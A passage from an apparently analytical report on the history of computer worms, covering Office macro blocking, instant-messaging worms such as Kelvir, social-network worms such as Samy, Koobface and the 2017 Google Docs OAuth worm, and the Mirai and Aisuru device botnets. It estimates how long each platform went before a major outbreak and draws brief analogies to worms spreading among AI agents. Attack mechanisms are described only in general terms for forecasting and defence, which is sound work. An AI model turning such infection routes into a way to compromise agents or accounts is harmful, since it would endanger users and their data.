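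Filtering mail before it reached users was more reliable, although the first attempts were crude. During the ILOVEYOU outbreak, many agencies blocked messages that contained the worm's name, and some also blocked emergency advice about it as a result. At least 14 variants appeared within days, and those with different subject lines got through the filters. Antivirus updates were also slow. The Department of Agriculture could not get the one it needed until after 1 p.m., partly because the supplier's customers worldwide wanted it at the same time.

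Continuous scanning by specialist firms caught far more, but it did not discourage the people writing email viruses. MessageLabs, which scanned over 3 million emails a day, stopped an average of one virus every three minutes in 2000, according to The Register's *Virus infection rates soar*. It detected 23,290 in May, the month of ILOVEYOU, and 30,678 in October. Mail programs also began to block attachments that could run as programs, including scripts like ILOVEYOU, with little inconvenience to users. Companies could hardly block Word documents, because their staff needed to exchange them.

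The obvious alternative was to let the documents through but block their macros. Martin reports that Office 2016 gave administrators this option when macro attacks were rising again. Sophos' *That didn't last* describes a setting that blocked macros in files from outside a company's network, even if a user wanted to run them. But it was off by default, and Sophos' *Office macro security* notes that small businesses and home users found it hard to turn on.

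In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It did so because attackers commonly used them to install malicious software, including ransomware, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Microsoft turned the block off later that year, then restored it. It scheduled the block for some business versions in October 2022 and for others in January 2023, more than 27 years after Concept and almost 24 after Melissa (Microsoft, 2022).

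The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). Many business customers still did not have Microsoft's default block on macros in June, so part of the fall probably came from attackers changing their methods in advance.

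## Instant messaging: many worms, little damage

By 2000, the year of ILOVEYOU, tens of millions of people were also using instant messaging programs, which showed users which contacts were online. Security researchers expected a worm to spread through these contact lists faster than any had spread by email. Many small worms followed, but none was clearly a major one.

ICQ, the first of the large instant messaging services, appeared in 1996. AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) followed in May 1997. Microsoft released MSN Messenger in July 1999 (ITPro, *Today in history*, 2009). August 1999 is a reasonable adoption date for the platform, because AIM alone had 18.1 million users in the United States that month, according to figures cited in *Yahoo!, MSN Encroaching on AOL Instant Messenger Lead* (Olavsrud, 2000).

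Instant messaging kept gaining users. MSN Messenger had more than 29.5 million users across 12 countries in February 2001, according to Microsoft's *MSN Messenger Service Becomes No. 1 Instant Messaging Service Worldwide* (2001). By April 2005 more than 155 million people were logging in to it each month, according to Microsoft's *Enhanced MSN Communication Services Deliver Compelling Opportunities for Advertisers* (2005). AOL's services had 41.7 million home users in the United States in September 2001, according to Internet News' *IM Race Heats Up*.

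### From Hello to Kelvir

The first worm on these services was Hello, which appeared on MSN Messenger in May 2001. Choke followed in late June, inviting an infected user's contacts to accept a file. *Viruses wiggle into IM chats* (Hu, 2001) described both as fairly harmless next to the big email worms. Experts told Hu that August that they knew of no attack on AIM, ICQ or Yahoo's service. But *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures* (Mannan and van Oorschot, 2005) lists an AIM worm from July 2001 that stole login details, so even specialists were missing small outbreaks. In February 2002 another worm on MSN Messenger used a browser flaw that Microsoft had only just fixed. The Register reported that it took over every machine in one twenty-person office.

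Attacks became common in 2005. Bropia, another MSN Messenger worm, appeared in January, according to eWeek's *Latest MSN Messenger Worm Can Hijack System Info*, and the similar Kelvir came within weeks. Both tricked users into running a file that gave attackers remote control of the machine. Securelist's *Death of the IM-Worm?*, a retrospective from Kaspersky Lab, concludes that their creators wrote them for money, probably collecting a fee for each piece of advertising software the worms installed. It also describes many local outbreaks in the Netherlands, where MSN Messenger was unusually popular.

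Companies that sold protection for messaging, and so stood to gain from high numbers, published alarming totals. IMlogic counted 2,002 malicious programs on messaging services between January and mid-November 2005, against 134 in all of 2004, according to Datamation (2005). Kelvir alone accounted for 123 variants. IMlogic called the increase 2,200%, although its own two figures give about 1,400%. Its competitor Akonix counted only 347 attacks in all of 2005, according to eWeek's *Storm Worm Touches Down on IM*. The wide gap suggests that the two companies were counting different things. Neither total measures how far the programs spread, since a new variant adds one to the count however many machines it infects.

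Figures for infected machines are scarcer and much lower than those for Melissa or ILOVEYOU. Dark Reading's *New IM Attacks, Bugs Signal Stealthier Exploits* reports Akonix's claim that an attack through MSN Messenger infected about 10,000 desktops at a large software company, which Akonix would not name. In Datamation's *IM Users Being Duped Into Security Laxes*, an analyst at CERT cited reports of tens of thousands of systems compromised by trickery over instant messaging in general, so that figure cannot be attributed to any one worm.

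### Reuters switches off its messaging service

The best-documented disruption was on a private network. Reuters, the news and financial data company, ran a messaging service for its staff and clients that was based on Microsoft's software and had more than 60,000 active users. On 14 April 2005, a variant of Kelvir began sending links to the contacts of infected users. Microsoft warned Reuters at about 8:30 a.m. London time, and Reuters shut the service down at 10:11, according to WatersTechnology's *Reuters Cuts Off IM in Worm Scare*. The company's own news report, Reuters (2005), instead puts the shutdown five hours after the company first detected the worm.

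Reuters and Microsoft added a filter to block the worm, and the service returned at 7 a.m. on Friday, after almost 21 hours offline. Very few users had caught the worm. A Reuters executive told CRN's *Reuters Puts IM Back Online* that about 100 had called in and that the worm had affected only "a handful" of customers. A spokesman said in Rohde's *Reuters shuts down system to fight Kelvir IM worm* (2005) that the company had no reports of infected users. A recipient had to follow the link and then download a program to catch the worm, and the newest release of the Reuters software was not vulnerable. The head of IMlogic said the flood of messages had slowed the network, but most of the disruption came from the shutdown.

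### The forecast of a thirty-second worm

Some experts told Hu in 2001 that serious outbreaks on messaging services were only a matter of time. The security company Symantec later simulated a messaging worm and found that it could infect 500,000 machines in about 30 seconds, even if each user had only three contacts whose machines were not already infected.

If each infected machine infects three more, the total passes 500,000 in the twelfth round (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹² ≈ 797,000). For the worm to do this in the forecast thirty seconds, each round could take only two and a half seconds. Hardly anyone reads a message and opens a link that fast, so the forecast made sense only for a worm that exploited a flaw in the messaging software and ran without a click.

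Mannan and van Oorschot explained why the contact list mattered so much. Worms such as Code Red looked for targets by trying internet addresses, and many attempts failed because the address was unused or the machine was not vulnerable. A contact list gives a worm the names of people who are online at that moment, nearly all of them running the same software. An email address book is less useful to a worm because a recipient may not check mail for hours.

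The connections between users on these networks also made it easier for a worm to spread. Mannan and van Oorschot cite Smith's *Instant Messaging as a Scale-Free Network*, which studied 50,158 users and found that any two were four or five steps apart on average. Disconnecting the 10% of users with the most contacts would still have left 90% of the rest connected to one another.

Others were more willing to predict an attack. Symantec expected the next big worm to exploit messaging software and spread faster than any before it (Metz, 2004, *The Next Big Virus Threat*). In autumn 2005 Jose Nazario, who studied worms at Arbor Networks, told Fox News (*Researchers*) that he was "very surprised" not to have seen a fully automatic messaging worm yet. Few of these forecasts had a deadline, but *Instant messaging vulnerabilities and exploits* (2009), a repost of a Symantec paper, said that a messaging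 worm capable of infecting tens of millions of computers in a few hours would more than likely appear within a decade. The original paper was written no later than January 2009, so the decade had ended by January 2019, and no messaging worm had spread on that scale.

### Why nothing like ILOVEYOU followed

Symantec's Eric Chien, who had publicised the simulation, also told Enterprise Systems Journal's *Best Practices* (2004) that a very fast worm would probably stop its own spread by overloading the central servers that carried the messages. The operator could then filter out the worm and refuse connections from anyone whose software still had the flaw. Code Red, by contrast, was still circulating three years after its release because nobody could force the owners of infected machines to repair them.

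Microsoft used that power in February 2005. On 8 February it announced a flaw in how MSN Messenger handled pictures, which Mannan and van Oorschot judged could have carried a worm without any action by the user. Microsoft had planned to start with an optional update. After someone published working attack code, the company barred users from logging in until they had updated, starting on the evening of 10 February, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Make MSN Messenger Fixes Mandatory*. ZDNet reported in *MSN Messenger flaw highlights 'serious' security threat* that the consultancy Gartner praised the response but warned that providers might not manage it next time. Microsoft forced another upgrade in September 2007, according to ABC News' *Messenger Hole Forces Update*.

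Central servers also helped against slower worms. MSN blocked messages containing the kinds of link and file name the worms relied on. In November 2010, Microsoft temporarily turned off clickable links in one version of Messenger to contain a worm, according to WeLiveSecurity's *IM to spread malware* (2010). Mannan and van Oorschot doubted that such measures were enough, since attackers could vary their messages and an infected machine could spread other worms by email. Securelist reports that attackers turned to AIM partly because MSN's blocks had made its users harder to fool.

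Even so, central control is the best-supported explanation, provided it includes the forced updates. Reuters needed at least an hour and a half to act on a warning. A worm that could infect half a million machines in thirty seconds would have done so long before then, and blocking it would have limited only the later damage. The mandatory update removed the opportunity for such a worm in advance.

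The separation between networks explains much less. In 2001 an AIM user could not message someone on MSN or Yahoo, so a worm written for one service could not simply spread to another. But MSN Messenger alone had more than enough users for an outbreak the size of ILOVEYOU. The separation also partly ended in July 2006, when Microsoft and Yahoo began linking their services to form what Microsoft (2006) described as a community of almost 350 million accounts. eWeek's *MSN, Yahoo Link IM Networks* (2005) had reported fears that linking them would worsen security, but no ILOVEYOU-sized worm followed.

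The need for a click can explain why the thirty-second worm never appeared, but ILOVEYOU needed a click too. Clicks may have been harder to get over instant messaging. An MSN product manager told Hu that users had to pass several warnings before they could download and run Choke, and a suspicious recipient could ask the sender, who was online. In the three-contact example, an outbreak stops growing if no more than one recipient in three runs the file. But real contact lists were often longer, so caution would have slowed most worms without necessarily stopping them.

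People left these services too late for their departure to explain why the worms did little damage. MSN Messenger, by then renamed Windows Live Messenger, had more than 330 million monthly users in July 2009, about twice as many as when warnings about the worms peaked.

Another explanation, from Securelist, is that the attackers no longer wanted a large outbreak. Early versions of Kelvir spread without limit. Later ones often waited for a command from the person controlling the infected machines, who could keep the outbreak small enough to escape notice by antivirus companies and the police. This is a security vendor's reading of the attackers' motives, but the change in how the worms worked supports it. The explanation fits the slow, profitable attacks of 2005 better than those of earlier years, when many worm authors still wanted attention.

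### The lag, and what a forecaster could have known

None of these worms clearly qualifies as major. Kelvir comes closest, because it led Reuters to take its messaging service offline for most of a day. But that service had only 60,000 users, few of whom were infected, while MSN Messenger had 155 million, so this does not count as a widely used service being forced offline. MSN Messenger itself was down for most of a day in October 2004 while a worm called Funner was spreading, but Microsoft linked the failure to system maintenance, according to eWeek's *New Worm Attacks MSN Messenger As Service Falters* (2004). The 2010 worm may have been larger than either. In a notice reposted as *Security alert*, Microsoft said the worm was trying to spread through many of the world's largest messaging and social networks. Turning off links did not take the service offline, so classing this worm as major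 would require a count of infected machines.

Instant messaging is therefore best treated as a censored case, at least up to November 2010. The table also gives the lag if the Reuters shutdown is counted.

| Starting point | Lag to first worm (May 2001) | Lag if Reuters counts (April 2005) | Time without a confirmed major worm (to November 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICQ, 1996 | 4 to 5 years | 8 to 9 years | About 14 years |
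| AIM, May 1997 | 4 years | 7 years 11 months | 13 years 6 months |
| MSN Messenger, July 1999 | 1 year 10 months | 5 years 9 months | 11 years 4 months |
| Adoption, August 1999 | 1 year 9 months | 5 years 8 months | 11 years 3 months |

At the end of 2005, a forecaster had good reasons to expect a major worm soon. Small worms were becoming more common, a simulation had shown how fast a large one could spread, and Microsoft had just fixed a flaw that such a worm could have exploited. But the simulation estimated only how fast a worm would spread once released on a network full of vulnerable machines, not how likely that was to happen. That likelihood depended on whether attackers wanted a large outbreak and whether they found a flaw before the operator fixed it. The rising number of small worms was poor evidence on both points, since many came from people who preferred to stay unnoticed.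 A run of small incidents among AI agents could mislead forecasters in the same way.

In February 2005, attack code was public while many users still had the vulnerable software. If the update had been slower or an attacker quicker, instant messaging might have had a major worm, so the quiet years do not prove that the warnings were foolish.

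## Social networks and web accounts: Samy, Koobface and the Google Docs worm

Social networks were centrally controlled, like instant messaging, but major worms still spread through them and through webmail services several times between 2005 and 2017. Most of these outbreaks ended within hours or days.

### How a web page passes on an attack

Social networks display material posted by their members, which should contain only text, pictures and harmless formatting. If a site fails to filter out a program hidden in that material, a visitor's browser runs the program as though it came from the site. Security researchers call this flaw cross-site scripting. Because the visitor is usually logged in, the program can use the visitor's account, and it may be able to copy itself onto the visitor's own page and spread to the people who view it. Any site that shows one member's content to another,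 including Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, needs some protection against this kind of attack.

The flaw was known well before anyone built a worm on it. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005) mentions a related weakness in Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, that came to light in 2001. In *Spectator*, Livshits and Cui argue that a worm like Samy would have been nearly impossible until websites adopted a technique that lets a page exchange data with the site in the background. An attacker then no longer had to trick people into clicking a link, because viewing a page was enough. As with Word and Outlook, a useful new feature made an old weakness much more dangerous.

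### Samy, October 2005

A 19-year-old in Los Angeles who called himself Samy released a worm on MySpace just after midnight on 4 October 2005. MySpace had 32 million members and was the fourth most popular site on the web. When someone viewed an infected profile, the worm sent Samy a friend request from their account and added a line to their profile calling him their hero.

By Samy's account, he had 200 friend requests after eight hours. After 13 hours he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. Those figures imply that the total was doubling about every 55 minutes. At that rate, it would pass a million about 19 hours after the release. Help Net Security's *Cross-Site Scripting Worms and Viruses* gives a figure of over a million altered profiles, which is therefore plausible, although nearly all of the growth must have come in the last few hours.

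MySpace had to shut down its site to stop the Samy worm. Livshits and Cui said in a presentation that the site was offline for two days, but their paper reports only that it was still struggling to work at normal speed two days later. Samy was a major worm by either account. It did little lasting damage, and its author mainly wanted to be famous. MySpace deleted his account and took legal action, and Twitter later said the case led to a felony charge and a sentence.

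Defenders had years of warning about the flaw but much less about worms that could use it. On 13 October, nine days after Samy's release, de Vries (2005) wrote in *myspace hack*, a post to a security mailing list, that Samy looked like an excellent example of a cross-site scripting virus. Someone had announced a paper on such viruses to the same list a few hours earlier.

Others soon copied the method. Livshits and Cui list eight such worms between October 2005 and January 2007, on social networks, gaming sites and Yahoo's webmail. The Yahoo worm, Yamanner, affected close to 200,000 users in June 2006. It mailed itself to everyone in their address books and collected the addresses for spammers.

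In December 2007 a worm on Orkut, Google's social network, spread to hundreds of thousands of members overnight, according to Dark Reading's *Google's Orkut Social Network Hacked* (2007). Its author left a note in Portuguese saying it was meant to show how dangerous Orkut could be. Google repaired the flaw the same day. The damage stayed small largely because the author did not want to do more, and one researcher who caught the worm thought a malicious version could have harvested hundreds of thousands of Google accounts.

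### Twitter, April 2009 and September 2010

The Easter weekend worm on Twitter used the same type of flaw. Its author, 17-year-old Michael Mooney, said he made it out of boredom, according to eWeek's *Twitter Worm No Longer Security Threat*. Nevada Appeal's *Computer worm infects Twitter* reports that it also promoted StalkDaily, a rival site he had created. The worm began at 2 a.m. on Saturday 11 April and was still causing trouble in the early hours of Monday. Twitter secured the infected accounts after each wave, but the worm came back three times, which suggests the early repairs were incomplete.

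The mouse-over worm of September 2010 was much larger but lasted only a few hours. Twitter learned of it at 2:54 a.m. Pacific time on 21 September, about half an hour after it surfaced, and had fixed the main problem by 7 a.m. The victims included the White House press secretary, Robert Gibbs, whose account sent the worm to more than 97,000 followers, according to Threatpost.

The attack seems to have started when a Japanese researcher set up an account to demonstrate the flaw as a warning (Hosaka, 2010, *Twitter hack*). According to Sean (2010), in *Twitter onMouseOver Spam*, a programmer named Magnus Holm then wrote a worm that did nothing except spread, and a 17-year-old soon released a more aggressive one. Dozens of people exploited the flaw that day, and some versions sent users to pornographic sites. Twitter considered most of the attacks pranks or promotion and found no stolen account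 information.

The Washington Times (2010) described the flaw as previously unknown, but Twitter had found and fixed it the month before, and a later update to the site brought it back. The public demonstration gave only hours of warning before the first damage, although Twitter had known about the flaw for weeks.

### The Google Docs worm, May 2017

On 3 May 2017 Gmail users began to receive what looked like an invitation from a contact to view a document. The link led to a genuine Google page, which asked them to give an app called "Google Docs" access to their account. The app belonged to an attacker, and it sent the same invitation to the contacts of everyone who agreed. It gained access through OAuth, a standard that lets people connect an outside app to an account without revealing their password. The attack worked because Google had let the attacker register an app under the name of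 a Google product, and it did not need a cross-site scripting flaw.

Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) says the company ended the campaign within an hour. According to Gizmodo, members of Google's security team said the app was removed 30 minutes after the first report. Google also cancelled all the access the attacker had gained, so users did not have to do it themselves.

Google said the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. Gmail had over a billion users, so The Next Web (2017) and others converted this to about a million people, which is an upper limit. However, Google would probably have quoted a smaller percentage if the number had been below 100,000, so the worm was very likely a major one.

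The attacker's motive is unclear, but Tripwire thought the most likely aim was to collect contact details to sell to spammers. An expert quoted in Inquirer's *Google Docs phishing scam doused after catching fire* suspected that the worm had spread much further than its author expected and was "maybe undone by its own success". Vice agreed that the worm's speed exposed it, partly because it hit large media companies that reported on it at once. The Russian hacking group APT28 had already used a similar technique. An attacker who used the technique on a few chosen people would have been much harder to notice.

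The Google Docs worm had an unusually precise warning. In October 2011, Andre DeMarre told a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that an app could pose as Google to win users' trust. He added that on a social platform it could spread through their accounts and become "a sort of worm". DeMarre says he also reported the problem to Google in 2012 and suggested checking that an app's name matched its web address. Google told him it would rely on detecting abuse instead. The worm appeared 5 years and 7 months after his 2011 warning. Google's detection worked quickly, but only after the worm had tricked a very large number of people.

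### Why most of these outbreaks were short

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from acting on another, so a cross-site scripting worm usually stays within a single site. Livshits and Cui call such worms "centralized" for this reason. Every copy is on one company's servers, so the company can delete the copies and close the hole for all its members at once, which nobody could do for Code Red. The Google Docs worm spread by email, but Google could also cancel the access that the worm depended on.

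Central control shortened these outbreaks but did not keep them small. Samy spread for most of a day and altered about one in 32 MySpace profiles. The Google Docs worm lasted about an hour and reached fewer than one in 1,000 Gmail users, but Gmail was more than thirty times the size of MySpace, so the number of victims may have been similar. Operators seem to have become faster at stopping worms between 2005 and 2017. This is weak evidence, though, because Samy spread whenever someone viewed an altered profile, while the later worm needed each victim to click a link and then grant access.

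The same operators were less reliable at preventing outbreaks. Google left a known weakness open for five years, and a Twitter update reintroduced a flaw. Microsoft did better in February 2005, when it forced users to update MSN Messenger. Central control lets a company act early, but the company still has to decide that an attack is likely enough to justify the trouble.

### Koobface, 2008 to 2011

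Koobface, whose name is an anagram of Facebook, lasted far longer than the others. It appeared on Facebook in May 2008, according to NDTV's *Attacker that sharpened Facebook's defences*, or in July, according to Computerwoche's *Researchers take down Koobface servers*. Users received a link to a video, apparently from a friend, and were then asked to update their video software. The update was actually the worm, which gave a criminal group control of the computer and sent the link on through the victim's social network accounts.

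Facebook could remove the links but could not repair its users' infected computers. It suspended accounts that seemed to belong to infected users until those users had run a free antivirus scan. The group kept changing the worm, and the security company Trend Micro counted 136 versions of its main component. Koobface also spread to nearly every other large social network, so no single operator could remove all the links. Kaspersky estimated in 2010 that the group controlled between 400,000 and 800,000 computers.

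It is uncertain how quickly the defences worked. Facebook's security chief said in 2010 that the company typically dealt with suspicious posts within an hour or so, according to an article on NDTV's site. Blacklists of dangerous websites run outside Facebook were much slower. Thomas and Nicol, who monitored Koobface for a month in early 2010 for *The Koobface Botnet and the Rise of Social Malware*, found that these blacklists recognised only 27% of the threats and took four days on average, by which time most people who were going to click had done so. The Koobface accounts they identified had sent links to over 213,000 users and drawn more than 157,000 clicks. Their result shows that blacklists alone were inadequate, but it does not contradict Facebook's figure, because Facebook kept its own blacklist and also looked for unusual logins and sudden bursts of messages.

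The group ran Koobface as a business. Villeneuve (2010), in *Koobface*, estimated that the group earned over $2 million between June 2009 and June 2010. It was paid for clicks on advertisements and for installing other companies' software, including fake antivirus programs. This estimate is better founded than most figures for the cost of worms, because the investigators found archived copies of the group's own systems on one of its servers. Another server sent each day's earnings by text message to four Russian mobile numbers. Divided by Kaspersky's range for the number of infected computers, the income comes to only about $2.50 to $5 per computer a year, so the operators had to keep a very large number of machines infected, whereas a prank could satisfy its author even if it ended in a day.

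Police made little progress because the victims lived in many countries, and the crimes in any one country looked minor. Villeneuve's team tried to dismantle the network in November 2010 but expected the group to rebuild it. In March 2011 Facebook helped disable the server that directed the infected computers, and by January 2012 the company had seen no sign of Koobface for over nine months, according to AFP's *Koobface computer virus gang unmasked* (2012). Koobface had been active for almost three years and ended because the group also relied on a central server. Researchers then publicly named five suspects in St Petersburg. Benton's *Web Gang Operating in the Open* says investigators and officials had known the suspects' identities for years.

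An infected AI agent running on its owner's computer would pose a problem similar to Koobface's. A website could delete the harmful messages the agent posted but could not clean up the agent.

### The lag on each site

MySpace launched in August 2003, had a million monthly visitors by June 2004 and passed 22 million members by July 2005, according to EBSCO. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. The later date is the best substitute here for an adoption date. Google was promoting OAuth by November 2008 (Google, 2008). It is harder to date OAuth's widespread use, but DeMarre assumed in an October 2011 warning that people already trusted permission pages, so that month is a rough adoption date.

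| Platform | First major worm | Lag from launch | Lag from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace | Samy, October 2005 | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months (from June 2004) or 3 months (from July 2005) |
| Facebook | Koobface, between May 2008 and November 2010 | 4 years 3 months to 6 years 9 months | 1 year 8 months to 4 years 2 months |
| Twitter | Mouse-over worm, September 2010 | 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 1 year 9 months |
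| Google account permissions | Google Docs worm, May 2017 | 8 years 6 months | 5 years 7 months |

The range for Facebook is wide because the date when Koobface passed 100,000 computers is uncertain. Koobface appeared in May 2008, and the press had reported Kaspersky's estimate by November 2010.

Samy appeared 2 years and 2 months after MySpace launched. The lag for social networks as a whole was somewhat longer, since MySpace was a response to an earlier network, Friendster. Twitter went longer than MySpace before its first major worm, even though Samy had made the method famous before Twitter existed. An attacker still had to find a flaw in Twitter's site and exploit it before the company fixed it.

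The Google Docs worm is better treated as a separate case, because it abused permissions that users had knowingly granted. AI agents need the same kind of permissions to read and send their users' mail. For that part of the risk, its lag of eight and a half years may be a closer precedent than Samy's two. But it is only one case, and the attack had been feasible for much of that time.

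## Internet-connected devices: Mirai

In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders and used them to knock well-known websites offline. Google could end the 2017 worm within an hour because it controlled the permissions that the worm relied on, but no single operator controls these devices. Dozens of companies make them, households and small businesses own them, and nobody can reach them all to repair a flaw.

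### A platform without a launch date

These devices reached the market one product at a time, so they have no single public launch date like Twitter's. They still work as a platform because they are all connected to the internet and many run versions of Linux. One program can therefore infect products from many makers.

Counts of connected devices are little help in deciding when the platform began. Radware's *A Quick History of IoT Botnets* cites a Gartner estimate of 6.4 billion in use in 2016, but that figure includes everything from vehicles to toasters. Mirai controlled about one in 10,000 of them at its peak.

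Home routers spread with household broadband in the early 2000s, so 2000 is a reasonable launch date, give or take a few years. The latest reasonable adoption date is 2008, when someone released a program built to infect routers. Dating adoption by an attack is somewhat circular, and it shortens the lag. But sales figures would not be much better, because they don't show how many devices a worm could reach from the internet.

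### Router infections and the Carna census

The 2008 program was Hydra, which could spread between routers and whose code anyone could download, according to Trend Micro's *Into the Battlefield*. It built botnets, which are groups of infected machines that one attacker controls. A related program, Psyb0t, became known in January 2009. Its owner claimed more than 80,000 infected devices before shutting it down. Stratosphere IPS's *Timeline of IoT Malware* lists another router botnet, Chuck Norris, in 2010.

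The Carna botnet of 2012 was much larger. Its anonymous creators wanted to survey the whole internet, and ran their program on about 420,000 devices that had factory-set passwords or none. Their paper, *Internet Census 2012*, reports that the program reached about 100,000 devices within a day and that they identified some 1.2 million unprotected devices in all. They made no permanent changes, and restarting a device removed the program. They withheld the code because they thought others would abuse it. On some devices they found a malicious botnet called Aidra, which they believed had infected more than 50,000 devices.

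Carna ran on far more than 100,000 machines without their owners' consent, so it meets the numerical test for a major worm. Its creators' own system installed the program on each new device, but that doesn't rule Carna out, because Mirai also relied on a central server for that step. Unlike Mirai, Carna took nothing offline. Mirai is therefore the better endpoint for a comparison of damaging worms, though by numbers alone the lag ends in 2012 with Carna.

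Darlloz, a worm that attacked Linux devices, followed in 2013, and the BASHLITE botnets in 2014. Mirai was a development of BASHLITE.

### How researchers measured Mirai

Mirai got into devices through factory passwords that nobody had changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history from July 2016 to February 2017, mainly with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses used only to record incoming traffic. Mirai tried random addresses to find victims, so some of its attempts reached the telescope. Each attempt carried a distinctive mark that the researchers had hardly ever seen before the outbreak.

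The telescope recorded 116 billion of these attempts from 55 million addresses. The number of addresses greatly overstates the number of devices, because internet providers often give a home connection a new address. The team therefore counted how many devices were searching for victims at the start of each hour, and the highest count was about 600,000. This estimate has a far better basis than the Morris worm's figure of 6,000 machines, which was based on a guess.

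To supplement the telescope data, the researchers set up decoy devices to collect copies of Mirai and used a simulated infected device to record the commands Mirai's operators sent. They had more difficulty identifying the real devices, and could name the type or maker in only about a third of the responses they collected. Most of those came from cameras, video recorders and home routers.

The outbreak began on 1 August 2016. In the first minute, 834 devices started searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 after 20 hours. Infections at first doubled every 75 minutes, about half the pace of Code Red, perhaps because the devices were slow and had poor connections. By September Mirai had settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, so it passed the 100,000 threshold within two months. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for about 40%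 of the infections.

### The attacks of autumn 2016

Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it stops responding. They began attacking OVH, a French hosting company, on 18 September. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the traffic at nearly 1 terabit per second.

Three days later they hit Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, with 623 gigabits per second. The blog had faced 269 such attacks since 2012, and this one was 35 times larger than the average. In a sample of the attacking addresses, 96% were ones the telescope had identified as Mirai.

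The most disruptive attack, on 21 October, struck Dyn, a company whose servers translate website names into internet addresses. Many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Only 71% of the attacking addresses matched Mirai this time, so Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that other machines may have taken part. They also doubted that Dyn was the real target. The addresses under attack handled names for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same operators were attacking other gaming services that day, so much of the disruption was probably a side effect.

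Mirai also counts as a major worm under the second test, because its attack on Dyn forced widely used services offline. Mirai mostly harmed people who did not own an infected device. Half of the targets were in the United States, while most infected devices were in South America and Asia.

### What publishing the code did

On 30 September 2016, nine days after the largest attack on Krebs, Mirai's source code appeared on a hackers' forum. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but many people were clearly running their own copies. By mid-October newer botnets had overtaken the original. One of them attacked Dyn three weeks after the release.

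Publication of Mirai's code increased the number of operators, but the number of infected devices did not grow in step, because the operators' copies competed for the same devices. Each copy tried to remove its rivals from any device it took over, and some operators used Mirai to attack one another's servers. The number of infected devices rose to its peak of 600,000 only in late November, after some operators began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Antonakakis and colleagues cite a report that this attack cut off 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany.

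Hydra's and Aidra's code was also public, but neither led to an outbreak like Mirai. One likely reason is that Mirai's code came out just after the attacks on OVH and Krebs had shown what it could do. Withholding Carna's code did not prevent a later outbreak, since Mirai's creators built their worm without it.

Mirai's code has far outlasted the original botnet. *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) refers to thousands of variants, and *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) reported that the most popular ones had very little left in common. New botnets such as Evooo1Bot are still based on Mirai's code (Poireault, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, August 2026).

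Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai. They pleaded guilty in December 2017 and received probation the following year, after helping the FBI with other cases. They also contributed to WatchTower, a decoy system for detecting device botnets. The number of infected devices had already fallen to about 100,000 by February 2017, ten months before the guilty pleas, although *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* credits the three men's arrest with halting Mirai's expansion.

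### The largest device botnets in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent botnet is Aisuru. Cloudflare, which protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, estimated in late 2025 that it had between 1 million and 4 million infected machines. Tarre (2026), in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*, reports a lower estimate of more than 500,000 from the network operator Arelion. As with Mirai, estimates of the botnet's size depend heavily on who is counting and how.

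Attack volume is easier to measure. Aisuru's attacks peaked at 29.7 terabits per second in the third quarter of 2025, and Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reports a new record of 31.4, about 50 times the attack on Krebs. By Cloudflare's highest estimate, Aisuru had at most 20 times as many devices as Mirai had in September 2016, so each device probably sent more traffic too.

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Together the four had infected more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). American authorities seized domains and servers that the operators used to control the devices. The seizures could stop the operators from sending commands, but they did not fix the devices'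 weaknesses.

It is doubtful how much the operation achieved. Cloudflare blocked 251 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) calls the drop a likely result of the March operation, while Cloudflare (2026) says only that the operation may have caused it. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because half-year figures from Cloudflare (2026) imply about 130 such attacks in the first quarter. The attacks therefore increased sixfold in the three months after the operation, and they were still almost twice as common in the third quarter as in the first. Traffic that Cloudflare classifies as Mirai reached 57 petabytes in August alone, about a fifth of the network-layer attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

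A large device botnet can form without a worm. In November 2026 Google disrupted a botnet of 1.3 million Android devices, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Its operators got in through a backdoor in the devices' built-in software, which Google linked to the manufacturer, so the botnet did not need to copy itself from one device to the next.

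### Laws against default passwords

Since January 2020 California has required makers to give each connected device its own password or to make the user set a new one before first use. Britain banned the sale of devices with shared default passwords in April 2024. Both laws target the weakness that Mirai exploited. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) likewise recommends that manufacturers randomise passwords and that owners change them.

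The laws have not prevented larger botnets, although there might have been more without them. They apply only to new products, not to devices already in use, and they do not bind sellers in Brazil, Colombia or Vietnam, where many of the devices Mirai infected were located. They could still help in those countries if manufacturers changed their products worldwide, and devices from a handful of manufacturers accounted for much of Mirai's spread.

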